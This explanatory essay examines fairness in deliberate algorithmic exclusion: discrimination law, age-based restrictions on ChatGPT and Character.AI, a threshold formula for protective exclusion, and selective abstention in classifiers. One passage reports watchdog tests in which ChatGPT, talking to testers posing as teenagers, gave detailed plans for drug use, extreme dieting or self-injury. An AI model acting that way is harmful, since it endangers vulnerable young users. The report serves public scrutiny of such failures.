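# Fairness when an algorithm deliberately excludes some users

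## What it means to exclude users on purpose

Deliberate exclusion is a design choice that keeps an automated system from considering some people, or from giving them its output or service. A bank's credit team, a website's product managers or a government department may make this choice, or a legislature may order them to make it. The system may be a simple sign-up form that checks a date of birth, or a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions about new people.

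Some companies and governments say they exclude people to protect them, which is known as protective exclusion. Others want to protect third parties, or to keep a model from deciding cases it is likely to get wrong. Critics call exclusion discrimination whatever the motive. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because people use the word "exclusion" both for a rule that someone wrote and for a gap that nobody noticed, and partly because the same rule can be lawful in one line of business and unlawful in another.

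### Where designers leave people out

The simplest form of deliberate exclusion is an eligibility rule, which determines who may use a system at all. The Open University's online course *Ageism and age discrimination* gives the example of a gym that refuses membership to a 76-year-old man because of his age. A date-of-birth field on the gym's website could enforce the same rule. Another form is audience selection, in which an advertiser chooses who will see an offer before anyone applies. A landlord who hides a listing from some users, for example, never has to turn them down.

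With scoring, the system considers everyone, but the designer builds a disadvantage into the ranking. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, describes how a firm that wanted to avoid people of a certain ethnicity could select by postal code. The postal code would then be a proxy, data that stands in for a trait the system does not use directly.

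A designer can also exclude people at the output. A hospital might run a diagnostic model on every patient but set it to return nothing when its uncertainty passes a fixed threshold, a practice called selective abstention. A company can exclude people at the level of service by admitting them but giving them less. For example, OpenAI estimates the ages of ChatGPT users and applies a more restricted service to those it takes to be under 18.

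The stage at which people are excluded affects how much they can find out. The man at the gym knows that the gym refused him, and why. A user who never saw the landlord's listing has no refusal to complain about. People with low scores are in between. As Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, a bank customer who receives an automatic refusal online can't see the reason or whether the bank refuses women more often than men.

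### Exclusion that nobody chose

Many people drop out of automated systems although no one wrote a rule against them. Catherine Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic Exclusion*, gave this a name and a definition. Tucker, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses "algorithmic exclusion" for cases where an algorithm cannot make a prediction about a person because it has too little data about that person. She separates it from algorithmic bias with a standard equation from social science:

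Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the thing to predict, such as job performance or a risk score. X is the information about the individual. β is the set of weights that turns this information into a prediction, which analysts estimate from other people's data, and ε is the remaining error. Most worries about bias concern β. In the 1980s, for instance, a British medical school used a program that had learned from the school's earlier admissions files. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, it reproduced the staff's bias against women and people with an immigrant background. The program did assess those applicants, but its assessments were skewed. In algorithmic exclusion, the weights may be good, but the applicant's information is missing from X, so the applicant gets no assessment.

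Tucker's December 2025 policy proposal, *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, compares algorithmic exclusion to a satellite navigation system in a tunnel. The map may be accurate and the software sophisticated, but without a current location the driver gets no useful directions. Tucker also imagines a lender whose auditors compare approval rates by race and gender. Applicants without credit histories, formal employment records or stable addresses may never get as far as a decision from the model, so an audit of its decisions will miss them.

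Tucker attributes such gaps mainly to sparse and fragmented data. People produce fewer digital records when they have no smartphone, a limited data plan or a job that bars phones at work. Even when records exist, they can be fragmented, so that analysts cannot join them up. Firms match records using a "key", such as a name, street address, email address or phone number, and keys fail more often for people with unstable lives. The poorest American households move frequently, sometimes in and out of shelters. Phone companies in the United States reassign almost 35 million numbers a year, which can merge one person's history with a stranger's.

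Tucker cites an experiment by Neumann and colleagues to show how common missing predictions are. They recruited 35,000 panellists and asked data brokers, which assemble and sell consumer profiles, to predict the panellists' age and gender from the tracking files in their web browsers. Of 14 brokers, the most productive returned 14,342 predictions, and eight returned fewer than 600 each. This is good evidence that large commercial systems routinely make no prediction for most people. It is weaker evidence of harm, since someone whom an advertising broker cannot profile may lose very little. For settings where a missing prediction could keep someone from getting a loan or a job, Tucker relies more on illustrations. She describes as anecdotal her observation that loan records for Black borrowers contain more misspellings and blank address fields.

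### When leaving a gap is a choice

Software designers decide how a system handles renters with thin credit files, even though they don't decide which renters have them. The system can refuse the application, ask for other documents, estimate the missing values from similar people, or pass the case to a member of staff. Tucker reports that many systems, including those of companies that credit bureaus own or work closely with, return no prediction by default; their designers could have specified a different response.

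A team that has never checked may not know whom its system passes over, and that ignorance can excuse it for a while. But missing data are easier to detect than bias, as Tucker notes, because an auditor can count the cases in which a required input was absent at the moment of prediction. MIT Sloan, summarising her work for managers, advises firms to measure who receives no prediction and to treat each missing prediction as a failure. A firm that follows this advice knows whom it leaves out. If it could help them at a bearable cost but changes nothing, the exclusion is deliberate from then on.

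Boston faced this situation with Street Bump, an app that used the sensors in residents' phones to detect potholes as they drove. Poorer households had fewer smartphones and less mobile data, so the city risked collecting less information about roads in poorer neighbourhoods and repairing fewer of them. According to Tucker, the city responded by having only its own personnel collect data with the app. If officials had noticed the pattern and kept using residents' data to decide where to send repair crews, they could not have blamed the unequal repairs on the data.

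An exclusion can be deliberate and still be reasonable. US credit scores have traditionally counted mortgage payments and left out rent, and lenders have known this for years. In the 2023 census figures that Tucker uses, Black households account for 8 percent of owner-occupied homes and 19 percent of rented ones, so the omission affects them disproportionately. But including rent could also burden tenants. One company charges them $5 a month to report their rent, and legally requiring landlords to report it could push rents up. Nobody knows how much the extra data would improve the scores. A lender could reasonably decide to leave rent out for these reasons, but it would still owe renters an explanation, which it would not owe for a gap it had no way of knowing about.

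Discrimination law also considers what an organisation knew and failed to do. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter on law and machine learning, describes the rule for American schools whose students harass one another. The victim must show that an official with authority to respond "actually knew of and was deliberately indifferent to" the harassment. British disability law goes further and penalises some failures to find out. Under *Equality Act 2010, Part 2*, an organisation that treats a disabled person unfavourably because of something arising from the disability can plead ignorance only if it could not reasonably have been expected to know of the disability. An organisation also discriminates under this part of the Act if its ordinary practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage and it fails to take reasonable steps in response.

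### Who must prove what

Most deliberate exclusion is legal. A lender may turn away people with no income, and a car-hire firm may turn away people with no licence. The law intervenes when the exclusion involves a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex or disability for which the law restricts different treatment in a given field. US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is applying a neutral rule that burdens one protected group more without sufficient justification. The rough equivalents in the UK and the EU are direct and indirect discrimination. In a 2017 judgment, the UK Supreme Court described the ban on indirect discrimination as one way of trying to "level the playing field", since it covers rules that disadvantage a group even if nobody aimed them at that group.

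The main US employment statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers both. It forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (*Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare, § 2000e–2*). Employers rarely admit to this, so courts let claimants rely on circumstantial evidence. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* presents a common sequence as one of several. The rejected applicant first shows that they belong to a protected group and were qualified, and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the applicant has to prove that this reason is a pretext.

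Deliberate exclusion in software can be much easier for a claimant to prove. If the specification names sex or race, the reason is in writing, and the dispute moves to whether the employer can justify it. The available defences are narrow. Title VII lets an employer select by religion, sex or national origin where the trait is a genuine occupational qualification, reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. This exception does not cover race or colour, and the statute also rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

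Good intentions offer little legal protection. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven violated Title VII by throwing out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters. The city did so because white candidates had done better than Black and Hispanic ones, and it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court allowed such a step only where an employer has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

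In a disparate-impact case, the claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the claimant may treat the whole process as one practice, which could matter for models whose inputs are hard to disentangle. The employer can then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative practice that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. The U.S. Code thus attaches liability to a refusal, which brings disparate impact close to the case of the designer who knows of a gap and leaves it. A lender or employer who omits a group's data to save money has excluded those people deliberately but not because of their race, so a challenge would probably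 have to proceed as disparate impact.

That route became less certain in 2026. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional on this point. According to the department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the office reasoned that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal outcomes. The opinion also requires claimants to prove that a practice is unreasonable, according to the National Law Review. On June 30, the EEOC withdrew two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). Federal agencies had already stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases after a 2025 executive order (Bloomberg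 Government, *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026). The statute remains in force, and Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves private claims in place, so for now the doctrine depends largely on people who know they have a claim and can afford to sue.

In Great Britain, *Equality Act 2010, Section 13* defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic. For most characteristics, the section offers no general defence of justification, though the Act contains specific exceptions elsewhere. Under Part 2 of the Act, an organisation can defend indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a group, by showing that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

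Under British discrimination law, the claimant must first establish facts from which a court could conclude, absent any other explanation, that discrimination occurred. The organisation must then show that it did not. The official *Equality Act 2010, Commentary on Section 136* gives the example of a man of Chinese ethnic origin who applies for promotion and gets no interview, while white colleagues with less experience and fewer qualifications do. Once he has proved this, the employer has to disprove discrimination. In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the first step remains the claimant's. That step can be the harder one for someone whom an algorithm has screened out, because the company usually holds the information needed to compare them with other applicants.

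European human rights law treats indirect discrimination similarly. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that the effect of a practice matters regardless of the organisation's intent, and that the organisation can defend itself with an "objective and reasonable" justification. He regards this open-ended standard as a strength but also a weakness, because designers often cannot tell in advance whether a system complies.

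### Why the trait and the field matter: the case of age

Whether an algorithm may lawfully exclude people by age depends on how old they are and what they are applying for. Title VII does not list age, but a separate federal statute bans age discrimination in employment, and the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor, § 631* limits that ban to people who are at least 40. A recruiter whose software discards every applicant over 55 therefore risks violating that ban, while one who discards everyone under 30 breaks no federal age rule, although some states protect younger workers. The same section permits compulsory retirement at 65 for certain senior executives with a large enough pension. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects age, according to the table of statutes in *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*. The Fair Housing Act does not list age but does list familial status,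 so a landlord may not advertise a flat with the words "no children".

British law protects all age groups at work, including the young, but age is also the only characteristic for which *Equality Act 2010, Section 13* lets an organisation justify direct discrimination. The organisation must show that the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, the same test that applies to indirect discrimination. The gym that turned away a man of 76 could try to meet this test, but a gym that turned away Black applicants would not have that defence.

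*Equality Act 2010, Section 28* removes protection from age discrimination in services and public functions for anyone under 18, and the official *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* confirm that this was intended. A website may therefore refuse a 16-year-old because of her age without having to justify it under the Act, though it may not refuse her because of her disability or race. An adult whom the website mistakes for a child appears to keep her protection under the wording of the section, since she has reached 18, and the company would have to justify how it treated her.

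Protection under EU law also depends on the trait and the field. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers age, but only in employment and occupation. Even there, employers may treat age groups differently if they can justify it objectively, according to the European Parliament's summary. For sex, the European Commission's guide to the directives lists separate measures for employment and for goods and services. An online shop that refuses older customers would therefore need to consider national law more than the employment directive.

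### What to ask of any exclusion

Whether or not a statute applies, the first step is to establish who is actually excluded, since they may not be the people named in the written rule. A rule against children excludes the people a system classifies as children. Some of them will be adults, and excluding someone the rule was not meant to exclude is called wrongful exclusion. Some children will also get through, which is called missed exclusion.

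It also matters whom the designer means to benefit by excluding users. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Algorithmic Exclusion*, argue that deciding whether to include or exclude people requires asking who benefits from the technology. Inclusion itself sometimes harms people. Tucker generally wants more people to receive predictions, but she makes an exception for systems that use people's data against them. Her example is the US government's use of housing data to find citizens in public housing who live with undocumented relatives, so that it can remove the whole household. She also makes an exception for people who choose to keep their data to themselves.

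The effect of exclusion also depends on the fallback, meaning what excluded people get instead. A loan applicant whom the model cannot score may see a human underwriter the same afternoon, wait six weeks for one, or receive a form letter. The lender's software may treat applicants identically in all three cases until it declines to score them.

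## The case for excluding people for their own protection

The same service can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Most players of a slot-machine app lose a few pounds, but a player with a gambling addiction may lose the month's rent. Defenders of protective exclusion think a designer who knows this should treat the two players differently. They would keep people out of a service if those people face much greater harm than other users, cannot judge the risk well, and lose little by going without it. A warning is much less useful to someone who cannot stop playing than to someone who can weigh it.

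Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, called a general version of this argument "asymmetric paternalism". They favour rules that greatly help people who make poor decisions and place very little burden on people who make good ones. They applied the idea to retirement savings, consumer protection and family law. Such a rule need not benefit most of the people it covers. For example, a waiting period before a large purchase can be worthwhile even if nine buyers in ten would have gone ahead anyway, as long as waiting is only a small inconvenience to them.

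The case usually starts with children, because few people object in principle to adults making some decisions for them. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes research in which a watchdog group's staff posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour and then gave them detailed, personalised plans for drug use, very low-calorie diets or self-injury. More than 70 percent of American teenagers have turned to chatbots for companionship and half use AI companions regularly, according to a 2025 Common Sense Media study that Ortutay cites. The watchdog's tests show how the chatbot would answer a teenager who asked about these subjects, but not how many teenagers ask or how many come to harm.

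### How ChatGPT treats teenagers differently

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), explains how the company ranks three conflicting principles. Adults get wide freedom within broad limits of safety, so ChatGPT should provide flirtatious conversation if an adult asks for it and help an adult write a short story in which a character dies by suicide. For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom, so ChatGPT should refuse both requests. If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, the company says it will try to reach the parents and, if it cannot, will contact the authorities where harm is imminent.

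To apply this ranking, OpenAI must first work out who is a teenager, which affects adults too. Altman wrote that the company would use the under-18 version whenever it was in doubt, and that it might ask for ID in some cases or countries. He conceded that this compromises adults' privacy but called it "a worthy tradeoff".

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics a user discusses. All of these except the stated age are proxies for age. The model's estimate can override the date of birth given at sign-up.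 It can also change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may be moved to the teenage one. She can return to the ordinary version by proving her age.

When ChatGPT classifies an account as a minor's, it reduces exposure to graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. It also restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play, but the account stays open. OpenAI justifies these limits by citing research on how teenagers differ from adults in risk perception, impulse control, susceptibility to peers and emotional regulation. Parents who link their own account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory, and get a notification if the system detects acute distress.

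On August 18, 2026, OpenAI turned these restrictions into a product, ChatGPT for Teens, and began moving under-18s into it automatically. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes stricter rules on how the chatbot presents itself. It should avoid romantic language, do nothing to encourage emotional dependence, and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. OpenAI's head of youth and families, quoted in Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), added that it should not call itself a friend. Teenagers get more frequent break reminders and a warning before they upload sensitive images, and parents with linked accounts can receive alerts related to eating disorders.

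The rest of the launch concerned schoolwork. Study Mode, an existing feature, uses questions to guide students through a problem step by step. ChatGPT for Teens now tries to detect when a teenager wants to skip the work on an assignment, and steers them towards Study Mode. Teenagers or their parents can also schedule Study Hours, when the mode is on by default.

These features help the defenders' case because they make the fallback more useful. A 15-year-old can still learn algebra, write stories and ask about her health, so she loses less than if OpenAI closed her account. But the homework reminders do not protect anyone from the dangers that justified sorting users by age. They reflect a view about how teenagers should learn, which may be right, but the argument from unequal harm does not support it. An adult student misclassified as a teenager would presumably get the reminders too.

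### Character.AI and the end of open-ended chat

Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play characters, went further. On October 29, 2025, it announced that by November 25 it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban applied to roughly a tenth of its 20 million users, according to figures in SiliconANGLE (2025). Until then, minors could chat for two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower each week. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company promised them other creative activities, such as making videos, stories and streams with the characters. They could also generate images and read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The same article says the company initially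 judged users' ages by the type of character they chose to talk to.

The two companies are responding to different dangers. OpenAI's restrictions are based on the assumption that a chatbot can be safe for teenagers once its designers remove certain content and ways of talking. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, Character.AI said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If long conversations with an invented companion are themselves harmful, better filters will not help, and the designer has to remove the conversations.

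Character.AI's filters were far from perfect. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot on the platform modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. The company also had strong reasons of its own to act, since Nolan lists several lawsuits, at least one of them connected to a teenager's suicide, and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven companies' chatbots. A company under such pressure may exclude teenagers to limit its liability, whether or not most of them are better off. This is a reason not to treat the decision as evidence that the danger is as great as the company says, though it does not make the exclusion wrong.

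Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but questioned the claim that users lose little. She told Nolan that the company had not addressed how a sudden loss of access might affect young people who had become emotionally dependent on its characters. On this view, the users most at risk may also suffer most when the service ends, at least for a while. Lowering the daily limit in stages partly addressed this concern.

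In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Ambrose (2026) objects to blanket bans for a different reason. Ambrose warns legislators that bans would cut children off from beneficial tools, and recommends parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Defenders of ChatGPT's approach can accept much of this argument because that approach leaves most of the tool available, but Character.AI's approach is harder to reconcile with it.

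In October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned users that the platform would be wound down if no suitable buyer came forward. In the announcement, the company cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" but does not say how much the loss of teenage users contributed.

### From children to vulnerable adults

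If the reason for protecting teenagers is that they judge certain risks badly, it should apply to some adults too. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) defines vulnerability without reference to age. People are vulnerable when a permanent or momentary psychological characteristic makes it particularly difficult for them to choose autonomously and act with full consideration of the consequences. That includes an adult with major depression and someone in a manic phase that may be over in a month.

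Strümke and colleagues are concerned about recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, songs or products to show someone. Suppose a platform trains its recommender to keep people engaged. A user who likes tacos gets more and more specific taco recipes, which does no harm. But a depressed user may linger over posts about sadness and hopelessness, so the same software shows them more, which may deepen the depression even as engagement improves. A model can form an internal representation of depression from behaviour alone, without anyone programming it to look for depression. Strümke and colleagues also describe other settings that could exploit a vulnerability, such as in-game purchases for people with low impulse control and online gambling for people whose bipolar disorder makes them take more risks.

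They also suggest ways to detect the problem. An auditor could take a group of people with low impulse control and a comparison group without it, run an advertising model on both, and see whether it marks significantly more of the first group as likely buyers. With access to a neural network's activations, the auditor could check whether they separate the two groups. If they do, the network has probably learned to represent low impulse control and may be using it.

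Strümke and colleagues argue against exploiting vulnerable people but do not propose excluding them, so a defender of protective exclusion has to go further than they do. The smallest step is to withhold one kind of recommendation, such as casino adverts, from people who show signs of a gambling problem. These people lose almost nothing they would want on reflection. Closing their betting accounts is a much larger step, because some of them will be ordinary gamblers who enjoy betting and can afford it, and the company would be acting on its own inference without asking any of them.

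### Letting people exclude themselves

Gambling companies can already exclude people without inferring anything about them. Under self-exclusion, a gambler asks to be shut out for a fixed period, and the company must refuse their bets until it ends. In Great Britain, one registration with the national scheme GAMSTOP covers all online gambling companies that hold a British licence. The gambler chooses six months, one year or five years and cannot cancel early. When someone tries to open an account or log in, the company checks their details against the register.

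Self-exclusion lets people decide at a calm moment what they may do at a worse one. The ban on cancelling is essential because someone who could lift the block at the worse moment would have little protection from it. Self-exclusion also addresses two of the main complaints about protective exclusion, since the person has consented and the company does not have to guess who is at risk.

A self-exclusion scheme reaches only people who recognise that they have a problem, and the argument for protective exclusion is strongest for those who don't. It also cannot stop anyone from using an unlicensed site. A company could use signs of trouble to decide when to offer self-exclusion, leaving the decision to the customer. In ChatGPT for Teens, a teenager who sets Study Hours for herself is using a mild version of self-exclusion, but a 16-year-old cannot decline the age restrictions.

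### How sure a designer needs to be

A designer who relies on inference will exclude some people unnecessarily and must decide how much of this to accept. Let p be the probability that a particular user is at risk. If the user is at risk, exclusion spares them a loss L, which is the harm they would have suffered minus any good the service would have done them. If the user is not at risk, exclusion costs them a benefit B. The expected gain from excluding this user is pL and the expected cost is (1 − p)B, so exclusion does more good than harm when:

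pL > (1 − p)B

Adding pB to both sides gives p(L + B) > B, and therefore:

p > B / (B + L)

Suppose that L is 20 and B is 1. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. Of every 21 people exactly at the threshold, one is at risk and 20 are not, so about 95 percent of them are excluded without need. The sums balance, because sparing one person a loss of 20 makes up for taking a benefit of 1 from each of the others. The threshold falls quickly as the possible loss grows:

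| Loss spared (L) | Benefit lost (B) | Exclude if p is above | People excluded without need for each person at risk, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 16.7% | 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.8% | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 100 |

The 95 percent applies only to people at the threshold. The overall share of unnecessary exclusions is lower because people above the threshold are more likely to be at risk. Among 1,000 users who each have a 10 percent chance of being at risk, exclusion would prevent losses totaling 2,000 for 100 people and impose losses totaling 900 on the other 900.

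Defenders accept these numbers for the same reason that people accept child-resistant caps on medicine bottles. Most adults who struggle with a cap have no toddler at home, but the struggle lasts a few seconds and a poisoning can be fatal. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) makes a similar argument. It acknowledges that even the most advanced systems will sometimes have trouble predicting age, so OpenAI gives users the under-18 version when in doubt because that is "the safer route". A suicide cannot be undone, whereas an adult wrongly given that version loses some role play and can get it back.

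Under the same formula, a partial restriction can cover more people than a ban. If an ordinary user loses only 0.2 by being given the teenage version of a chatbot, and that version still prevents the whole loss of 20, the threshold drops to about 1 percent. But a milder restriction will often prevent less harm, and a ban will also prevent less if the people it turns away go to a less careful service. If exclusion prevents only a quarter of the loss, L falls from 20 to 5 and the threshold rises from 4.8 to 16.7 percent.

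In the formula, p is the chance that a user is at risk, which is easily confused with the chance that the user is under 18. Suppose a model gives a 40 percent chance that someone is a minor, and one minor in ten would come to serious harm. If adults face no such risk, p is 4 percent, which is below the threshold in the main example. A policy of treating every doubtful account as a teenager's therefore needs evidence about how often teenagers come to harm as well as a good estimate of age. The model's probabilities must also be accurate, and in many systems they are not.

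The formula doesn't account for who bears the losses. Twenty small losses spread at random across millions of users may not matter much, but they add up to a real disadvantage if they fall repeatedly on the same people, such as adults whose working hours lead the model to classify them as teenagers. B also varies between users. A teenager with nobody else to ask about an eating disorder may lose far more than the average user when a chatbot becomes more guarded. Some critics also argue that, whatever the formula's result, a small chance of helping someone cannot justify treating a competent adult as incompetent.

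Someone also has to choose L and B. OpenAI gives no figures for either in its posts explaining age prediction. A company might count its own legal exposure as part of L, which would lower the threshold, or its lost revenue as part of B, which would raise it. OpenAI shows no adverts in accounts it places in the teenage version, so it has some financial reason not to place adults there carelessly. The same incentive could also lead a company to leave teenagers in the adult version.

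### Privacy and the protection of whole groups

To find the few people at risk, a system has to examine everyone, and many people would regard a guess about their mental health as an invasion of privacy even if the company meant well. Strümke and colleagues consider it too risky to create, store or use records that label real people as depressed or impulsive, even though such records would make it easiest to test a recommender for exploitation. They suggest exploring synthetic records instead. They also doubt that users have really agreed to protective monitoring, noting that Facebook has offered suicide-prevention tools for more than a decade without democratic agreement on whether such interventions are desirable.

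Age prediction is less intrusive than predicting depression, but it raises a similar difficulty. In the post where he ranks safety above privacy for teenagers, Altman argues that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, but the age model uses the general topics of users' conversations. Adults who object can end the predictions by verifying their age, which requires showing a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

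Defenders can reply that companies already make such inferences for profit. Strümke and colleagues cite a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, about identifying users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure". The document also showed the company's interest in helping advertisers reach them at such moments. Forbidding the protective use would give those teenagers no privacy if the commercial use continued. However, this reply supports protective inference only on platforms that already hold the information. It does not justify collecting more, and a company that keeps a list of vulnerable customers to protect them may later use it for profit.

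European consumer law has traditionally distinguished the "average consumer" from the "vulnerable consumer", who is defined by traits such as age, credulity or infirmity. Some scholars now want the law to treat vulnerability as something that varies with the person and the situation. In *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, Goanta, a professor of private law and technology at Utrecht University, thinks this could crowd out protection for groups that always need it, including children, people with addictions and people with few digital skills. If everyone online counts as vulnerable, she argues, the category no longer identifies who needs extra protection. She adds that profiling is too unreliable to carry legal consequences for individuals, and that businesses could not know what the law required of them if their duties changed from one customer to the next.

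This is a strong objection to replacing group protections with individual scores. It is weaker against ChatGPT's design, which uses individual predictions to enforce a rule for a whole group. A 14-year-old gets the teenage version if the model predicts that she is under 18, whether or not she seems fragile. But if the model mistakes her for an adult, she loses a protection meant for the whole group, so a company that relies on prediction still needs some safeguards for everybody.

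When a safeguard imposes a small enough burden, the threshold formula supports giving it to everyone without inferring who is at risk. Suppose that 1 percent of users stand to suffer a harm of 20 units, and that a safeguard prevents this harm but imposes a burden of 0.1 units on everyone else. The threshold is then a risk of about 0.5 percent, and the average user's risk is above it. Per 1,000 users, the safeguard spares 10 people a total of 200 units of harm and burdens the other 990 by a total of 99. Perfect profiling could spare users at most those 99 units, or about 0.1 per user. If being profiled bothers people more than that, the designer should give everyone the safeguard without profiling them.

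Jain similarly told Nolan that the Character.AI features that foster emotional dependence affect adults as well as children. OpenAI could, for instance, stop ChatGPT from implying to any user that it has feelings, without estimating anyone's age. The case for limiting that rule to teenagers depends on how much adults would miss what it removes. Altman evidently thinks some would, since he wants adults who ask for flirtation to get it.

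## The case for excluding people to protect others or avoid bad decisions

Some designers exclude people for reasons unrelated to those people's own good. A lender may withhold a model's prediction about a loan applicant because the prediction is unreliable. An AI company may keep a powerful capability from most of its customers because a few of them could use it to attack a bank or a power grid. The lender's defence is that a bad prediction is worse than none, so it must show that applicants get better decisions without the model. The AI company must show that the attacks it prevents matter more than the legitimate work it obstructs.

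### How a model abstains

Selective abstention requires a measure of uncertainty and a cut-off. Suppose a lender's model calculates a probability p that each applicant will repay. Normally the software turns p into a prediction, "low risk" if p is above 0.5 and "high risk" if it is below, and shows it to a loan officer. With abstention, the software first calculates how uncertain the prediction is. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, use Shannon entropy, a standard measure from information theory. For two possible outcomes, the entropy in bits is:

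H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, because the prediction is then certain, and it peaks at 1 when p is 0.5. The designer chooses a threshold, and the software withholds every prediction whose entropy is at or above it.

With a threshold of 0.7 bits, the officer sees the prediction for an applicant with p = 0.9, because the two terms of the formula are about 0.14 and 0.33, which add up to 0.47. For an applicant with p = 0.75, the terms are about 0.31 and 0.50, which add up to 0.81, so the officer sees no prediction. The curve is symmetrical and crosses 0.7 at about p = 0.19 and p = 0.81, so the model abstains whenever p is between those values.

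| Probability of repayment | Entropy (bits) | Prediction without abstention | With a threshold of 0.7 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.47 | Low risk | Shown |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | Low risk | Withheld |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | Low risk | Withheld |
| 0.30 | 0.88 | High risk | Withheld |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | High risk | Shown |

Abstention can therefore help or hurt the applicant. An applicant who scores 0.30 avoids a "high risk" label that might have been wrong, while one who scores 0.75 loses a favourable prediction and perhaps a quick loan.

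The argument for abstaining is about error rates. If the model is well calibrated, three quarters of the applicants to whom it gives a probability of 0.75 will repay, so calling them all "low risk" is wrong a quarter of the time. The error rate is about 19 percent at the edge of the abstention range and 50 percent at p = 0.5. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, handing these cases to a person improves accuracy only if that person makes fewer mistakes on them than the model would. A doctor may well make fewer, since she can examine the patient and order another scan. It is less clear that a loan officer would. Sargeant and colleagues point out that neither a person nor a model can observe a default or a crime that has not yet happened.

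The probabilities also have to be calibrated for each group, because a model can be well calibrated across the whole population and badly calibrated for one group. Suppose it gives a repayment probability of 0.75 to members of a small minority who in fact repay 90 percent of the time. With the correct probability, their entropy would be 0.47 and the officer would see a favourable prediction. Instead, the software withholds the prediction because of a mistake in the model that the designer could correct.

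### When abstention widens the gap between groups

Much of the concern about abstention and fairness goes back to Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained models on five datasets in which earlier researchers had found models relying on misleading cues. One task was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, in a dataset of 156,848 chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and other devices instead of fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no device, whose condition doctors may have missed. The other tasks were to identify hair colour in photographs, toxicity in online comments, waterbirds in pictures, and logical relations between sentences.

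Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by the correct answer and the misleading cue, so that patients with fluid and no device formed one group. They then raised the confidence threshold step by step, so that the model answered fewer and fewer cases, and measured its accuracy on the cases it still answered. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. The group with the lowest accuracy at the start often gained little or nothing:

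- On the hair-colour photographs, its accuracy fell. The more confident the model was about these photographs, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On the X-rays, comments and bird pictures, its accuracy rose slightly at some thresholds and fell at others.
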